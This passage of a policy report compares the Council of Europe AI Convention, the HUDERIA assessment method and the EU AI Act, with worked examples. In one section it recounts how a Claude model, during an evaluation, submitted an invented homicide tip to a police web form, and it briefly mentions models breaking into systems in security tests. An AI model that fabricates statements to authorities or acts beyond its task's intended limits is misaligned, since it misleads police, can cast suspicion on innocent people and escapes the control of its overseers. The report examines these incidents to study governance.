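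**Repurposing** can turn a fairly harmless system into a dangerous one. In the drafters' example, face recognition software that people use to prove their identity is later used to pick out petty criminals at a concert. The people scanned at the concert have not chosen to use the software, and an error could lead to an arrest. The drafters recommend updating or repeating the assessment in such cases. They also count **technical immaturity** as a risk factor. If nobody has validated a similar design for a similar purpose in the same sector, they suggest extra controls, such as independent expert review or a supervised pilot.

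Two of the deployment factors are best understood together. The first is **closeness to a decision**. A system that takes or substantially informs decisions is riskier than one that provides peripheral support. The second is a high level of automation, where HUDERIA warns of **nominal oversight**, an "illusory" sense that a human is in control when the system does most of the work. For example, a benefits officer might approve 200 recommendations a day without opening a file. The system is effectively making the decisions, even though its formal role is to advise her. A team that judged closeness from the organisation chart would therefore underestimate the system's influence.

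Risk factors and harms overlap more than HUDERIA's definition suggests. Risk factors are supposed to affect probability, but three of the ten application factors cover how widely the system will operate, how many people it will affect and for how long. These mostly describe scope, and therefore severity. A team could easily count a system's size towards both probability and severity. The list also has no weights, so the number of factors present is a weak indicator of how dangerous a system is.

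### Can an assessment of one system detect harm from many?

Some harm to democracy may come from many systems that each do little damage. Suppose twenty companies run chatbots that answer voters' questions. Each has 500,000 users, with no overlap, and gives one in a thousand the wrong polling date. Each company would find that its chatbot misleads 500 people, and might call this insignificant in a country with millions of voters. Together, the chatbots would mislead 10,000 people, enough to matter in a close election. If the companies all built their chatbots on the same model, the errors might also be concentrated in the same districts.

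HUDERIA does address this problem. When judging scope, a team should consider cumulative effects on people affected now and in the future, and the drafters suggest three "big picture" questions:

- Could the system contribute to wider harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law when it operates alongside others with similar functions?
- Could it reinforce long-standing social harms, with knock-on effects for the people concerned?
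- Could it add to aggregate harm, for example to the environment or public health, in combination with systems that have similar impacts?

The first question applies well to the chatbots, and a conscientious team would realise that its 500 misled voters might be part of a larger problem. But the team could not calculate the total number of misled voters without knowing the error rates of its competitors, who have little reason to share them. HUDERIA also does not indicate how much of a collective harm one company should try to prevent.

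These questions also come too late, in the full risk and impact assessment that follows triage. Systems that do little harm individually are the most likely to drop out at triage, so the teams that most need the questions may never reach them. The COBRA resources include questions about effects on political processes when a system operates at mass scale, which would cover one chatbot with ten million users but perhaps not twenty chatbots with 500,000 each. Moving the first "big picture" question into triage would be an easy improvement.

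Even then, only a body that could see across companies, such as an electoral commission or a regulator, could measure the combined effect. The Convention is better suited to this problem than HUDERIA because Article 5 puts the duty to protect democratic processes on states. The explanatory report also tells Parties to consider the broader context, including effects on trust between citizens and government. But neither text gives them a procedure for adding up the effects of many systems. Published assessments would provide useful data for this, but HUDERIA leaves publication optional.

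### What the lists leave out

None of the 17 areas is devoted to loss of control over advanced AI, meaning a situation in which people can no longer stop or correct a highly capable system. Nor is there one for misuse that could cause mass casualties, such as using AI to develop a biological weapon. (The EU's AI Act has a category of "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models.)

The nearest entries are spread across the lists. They include the factor on automation and one on human oversight, which mentions "built-in operational constraints" that stop a system from exceeding its intended scope on its own. The repurposing factor refers to "dual-use" and "capability escalation" without explaining either. Physical integrity, the first area, includes the right to life, so it would cover deaths from any cause.

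The cybersecurity factor shows that this coverage is partial. It covers malicious people who might breach, corrupt or misuse an AI system, but not an AI system that breaks into other systems when nobody intended it to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models did this during security tests.

HUDERIA's lists are "illustrative, non-exhaustive and open-ended", so a team can add any risk it finds missing. According to the explanatory report, the Convention's purpose is confined to the Council of Europe's mandate and does not extend to regulating AI technologies as such. The drafters also acknowledged that AI would bring challenges they could not yet foresee.

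The first reply is true but doesn't help much, since a checklist is meant to remind people of what they might otherwise miss. The appeal to the mandate is weaker. Mass killing would violate the right to life, which is central to the Council's work, and the environment has its own area despite being less central. These risks had also been foreseen. The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 among the texts that inspired the negotiations, and in that declaration governments warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

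A better defence is that HUDERIA is meant for a particular system in a particular setting. A town hall choosing software for housing benefits does not need a question about biological weapons. But the method is also meant for private developers, and people can use a general-purpose model in almost any setting, including some its developer never considered.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

One such case occurred on 18 July 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for public tips. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

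According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and the other cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

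Had the Convention applied, its exemption for research would probably not have covered the test, because Haiku 4.5 was already available for use. Suppose a team had gone through HUDERIA's 34 risk factors beforehand. At least four should have prompted a warning:

- **Automation:** the model dealt with real websites without a person approving each step.
- **Closeness to action:** it submitted the form itself and did not merely draft a text for someone to check.
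- **Operational constraints:** the instructions ruled out several kinds of action, but a written instruction is not a technical barrier, and this one omitted forms.
- **Malfunction and out-of-scope use:** the team would have had to ask how an error could affect people outside the test.

A fifth, on monitoring and evaluation, bears on the delay, since more than eleven weeks passed before the police heard about the tip.

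The list of domains would have been less useful. Its entry for police work points to justice and the rule of law, both relevant to a false statement in a murder case, but to use it a team would have had to know that the test involved police websites. The pages were selected at random, so they could have fallen in any domain. The risk factors could have shown that the test was unsafe even if no one had predicted what would go wrong.

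Triage might still have ended the assessment early. A false tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, but a single one affects few people, and a team might have thought it improbable. After the event, Anthropic took the stricter step of switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This step is closest to "avoid", the top option in HUDERIA's ranking of remedies, and Anthropic could have taken it before the test began.

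## How they compare with the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on companies and public bodies. It is a regulation, a type of EU law that takes effect in every member state without national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, although many of its duties do not apply yet. The Convention binds states and lets them choose how to meet their obligations, while HUDERIA is not legally binding.

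Most of the Act's duties fall on **providers** and **deployers**. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything other than private purposes. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

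Stoyanova notes that the Act grew out of product safety law, while the Convention reflects the Council of Europe's human rights mandate. The Act therefore treats a risky AI system somewhat like a lift or a toy, which the manufacturer must check before sale.

| | Convention | HUDERIA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressees | States and the EU, if they ratify | Any public body or company that chooses to use it | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU |
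| Protected interests | Human rights, democracy, the rule of law | The same, divided into 17 areas of concern | Health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment |
| Grading of risk | By severity and probability, without fixed levels | Case by case, by scale, scope, reversibility and probability | Mostly by legal categories set in advance |
| Bans | States must assess whether some uses need one | None, but a team may abandon a system | Ten prohibited practices |
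| Impact assessment | States must have measures for it | The purpose of the whole method | Risk management by providers, rights assessment by some deployers |
| Remedies | States must provide a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision | Restoration or compensation, as recommendations | Complaint to an authority, explanation of some decisions |
| Exemptions | Defence; national security; research, unless tests could interfere with rights | None needed | Purely military, defence or security uses; research before release, except real-world tests |
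| Penalties | None | None | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

### Fixed categories and individual judgement

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Convention and HUDERIA use the same two variables, but differ from the Act in who applies them and when.

The EU's legislators did most of the risk assessment in advance when they wrote the Act. They banned some practices, set strict requirements for high-risk systems, required disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and left most other systems largely alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and the courts.

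When the Commission adds uses to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to consider how many people a system could harm, whether some groups would suffer more than others, and how easily the outcome could be reversed. These criteria are very similar to HUDERIA's, but the Commission applies them to a whole class of systems, while a HUDERIA team applies them to one system in one place.

Fixed categories can miss dangerous systems. The twenty chatbots that each give a few voters the wrong polling date probably would not be high-risk under the Act, because Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote and these are only meant to inform. The companies would mainly have to tell users that they were talking to a machine. A HUDERIA team would at least find democracy on its list, but it could decide at triage that the harm was too small to pursue. An employer, by contrast, cannot escape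 the Act's recruitment category by arguing that it had few applicants.

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III also falls outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This can apply, for example, when it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. Stoyanova gives the example of a tool that helps officials examine asylum claims. A wrongly refused claim could be disastrous for the applicant, but on her reading the tool is high-risk only if the tool itself, and not just the official's decision, poses a significant risk. The Act does not explain how to prove that the risk comes from the tool.

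She concludes that the Convention's lack of risk levels does not necessarily make its obligations weaker, since the Act's levels are uncertain. Her argument is weaker for systems that profile people, because these are always high-risk under the Act. The exceptions therefore matter more for software that sorts asylum files than for software that scores asylum seekers. A provider that relies on an exception must also document its reasons, and authorities can ask to see them. The Convention avoids the problem of classification mainly by letting each state decide which risks call for which measures.

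### Bans

Article 5 of the Act originally prohibited eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty, with similar effects
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
- predicting crimes by individuals solely from profiling or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images
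- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public by live biometric surveillance for policing, with exceptions

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two more bans. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

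Applying even these bans requires some judgement. A provider breaks them if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material.

The Convention prohibits no particular use of AI. Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or another measure for certain uses "where it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state therefore decides for itself whether a use is incompatible, and even then it only has to assess whether a ban is needed. The Act normally forbids an employer to use AI to read its workers' emotions from their faces. A Party to the Convention could forbid this practice, restrict it or conclude that existing labour law was enough.

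The Zero Draft had gone further. Stoyanova reports that it provided for direct bans on some systems, and for full or partial bans on others if authorities found an unacceptable risk that they could not otherwise reduce. The revised draft of January 2023 no longer contained these risk levels. The reasons are unknown because the negotiations were confidential.

### The most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules apply to models with **systemic risk**, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm to, for example, public health, security or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report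 serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model helps people make or use weapons of these kinds.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
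- **Cyber offence:** the model makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables people to distort others' beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

HUDERIA touches on some of these risks but has no area devoted to loss of control or mass-casualty weapons. The Code also suits these risks better because it starts from the model. A developer has to consider what the model could do in anyone's hands, before knowing where people will use it. HUDERIA is better at finding harms that depend on the setting, such as those that result when a clerk approves whatever the software recommends.

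### The employment agency's classifier

The employment agency's classifier, which filters and ranks job applicants, would be a high-risk system because Annex III covers systems meant for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The exceptions in Article 6(3) would not apply, because the classifier profiles people by using their personal data to predict how suitable they are for a job. If the agency used it only to check that applications were complete, as it might after a HUDERIA assessment, this would probably be a narrow procedural task and the high-risk duties would no longer apply.

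Suppose a software company supplies the classifier. (If the agency had it built and used it under the agency's own name, the agency would be both provider and deployer and would owe both sets of duties.) Article 9 requires the company to manage risks throughout the classifier's life. It must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
2. estimate the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse
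3. take account of what it learns from monitoring the classifier after sale
4. adopt measures against the risks, starting with better design

The company must test the classifier against performance measures it has defined beforehand, and Article 10 requires it to examine its data for bias that could lead to discrimination. It should therefore discover before the sale that the classifier wrongly rejects 15% of minority applicants and 5% of the others. But the Act sets no maximum gap between these rates. It requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", which the company is the first to judge. The company does not need an outside certifier either. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III for which one can be involved.

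The agency then has duties of its own. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with the same classifier would not need one. Assuming that the agency is a public body, it must describe before first use:

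- how, for how long and how often it will use the classifier
- which groups of people the classifier is likely to affect
- what specific harm they could suffer
- how staff will oversee the classifier
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

It must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act.

Much of a HUDERIA assessment would repeat this work. The agency could reuse its description of the classifier, its list of affected groups and its plans for oversight and complaints. The Council of Europe intended this overlap, since it designed HUDERIA partly to be compatible with the Act's risk management and fundamental rights impact assessment.

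HUDERIA's most useful addition would be the "zero questions" about whether the agency should use a classifier at all. Article 27 covers the risks of a planned use and does not require the agency to compare the classifier with the clerks who do the job now. HUDERIA would also have the agency assess separately what share of each group is harmed and how far it could undo a wrongful rejection. It also recommends consulting the people affected, which Article 27 does not require.

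The Act provides the outside check that HUDERIA lacks. Rejected applicants can complain to the authority and obtain an explanation of decisions based on the classifier, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated text. The maximum fine for breaches of most duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the same guide. The software company would have reason to worry about this, but the agency perhaps less, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The 2024 text of the Act also does not list Article 27 among the duties to which that maximum applies, so the penalty for skipping the assessment would depend on national law.

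### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The bans and the rules on general-purpose models remain in force, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the change for a general pause.

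The agency could avoid the duties for longer. If the company first supplies the classifier before 2 December 2027, the duties do not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. This gives the company a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the classifier fairer. However, the 2024 text limited this exemption for public bodies by requiring systems intended for them to comply by 2 August 2030.

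Another change would help the agency. Testing whether a classifier treats minority applicants worse requires knowing which applicants belong to a minority, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other systems. They may use the data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also protect it and delete it afterwards. The new article does not require deployers to look for bias.

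The Omnibus made several smaller changes too:

- Companies and public bodies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.
- Deployers can reuse parts of a data protection assessment in their fundamental rights impact assessment, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must provide a questionnaire for it.
- The AI Office gains exclusive supervision of many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.
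- AI in machinery moves largely to separate machinery rules, which must offer a similar level of protection.

The delay makes HUDERIA more useful in the EU for now. An agency that wants to assess a classifier in 2026 can use HUDERIA's questions a year before Article 27 applies, then reuse most of the results for the Article 27 assessment.

### How the treaty and the Act fit together

When the EU ratified the Council of Europe treaty in May 2026, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) had cited EU law on data protection, discrimination, online platforms and political advertising, and provided that the EU would implement the treaty "exclusively" through the Act and such other laws.

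Because the treaty covers much the same ground as EU law, the Commission argued that only the EU, and not its member states, had the power to join. That is why no EU country has signed it. The Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the EU does not get them, the Commission will propose that the member states be allowed to join as well.

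Article 27(2) of the treaty would matter more in that case. It requires Parties that are EU members to apply EU rules in their relations with each other, as long as they respect the treaty's object and purpose and apply it fully towards other Parties. France and Germany would deal with each other under the AI Act, but with Canada under the treaty. Parties outside the EU must also apply EU rules to each other and to EU members where those rules bind them. These Parties could eventually include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have signed the treaty and adopt much of the EU's market law.

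The timetables fit less well. If the last missing ratification arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, eight months before the Act's duties for systems such as the classifier begin to apply. Until December 2027, the EU would have to rely on the parts of the Act already in force and on older EU laws. Relying on them would not necessarily breach the treaty, which allows many kinds of measures, but the Act does not yet fully provide the protection promised in the declaration.

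The Commission's main reasons for ratifying were to promote a common international approach to AI regulation and to cooperate with states beyond the Act's reach. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the treaty as a global baseline and the Act as the higher standard within the EU.

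### What the treaty adds

The treaty would change little for most companies in the EU. The European Commission found that the Act already covered the treaty's principles to a large extent, and in more detail. The treaty is broader in one respect, because it applies to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether or not Annex III of the Act lists its use. But the EU plans no new legislation to cover the difference.

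The treaty could also make the Act harder to weaken. International agreements that the EU concludes take precedence over its ordinary legislation, so a future amendment that removed most of the Act's protections might put the EU in breach. The concern is realistic, since legislators used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the Act's main duties only days before they were due to apply. Yet the treaty lets each Party choose its measures, so it would rule out only drastic cuts and probably could not have prevented that 16-month delay.

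The case for the treaty is stronger in countries without a law like the AI Act. Suppose a local council in Britain uses AI to score people who apply for housing benefit. The AI Act does not protect them, because the council is outside the EU and uses the scores within the United Kingdom. If the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it would have to provide them with the remedies in Article 14. British law may already provide some of these remedies, but ratification would also require the government to report on them to other states.

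The treaty's effect will depend on how each country uses the freedom it allows. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures" for private companies. The United States has signed but has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and its signature alone does not oblige it to pass one. Switzerland is more promising because its government announced in February 2025 that it would ratify the treaty and amend Swiss law where necessary.
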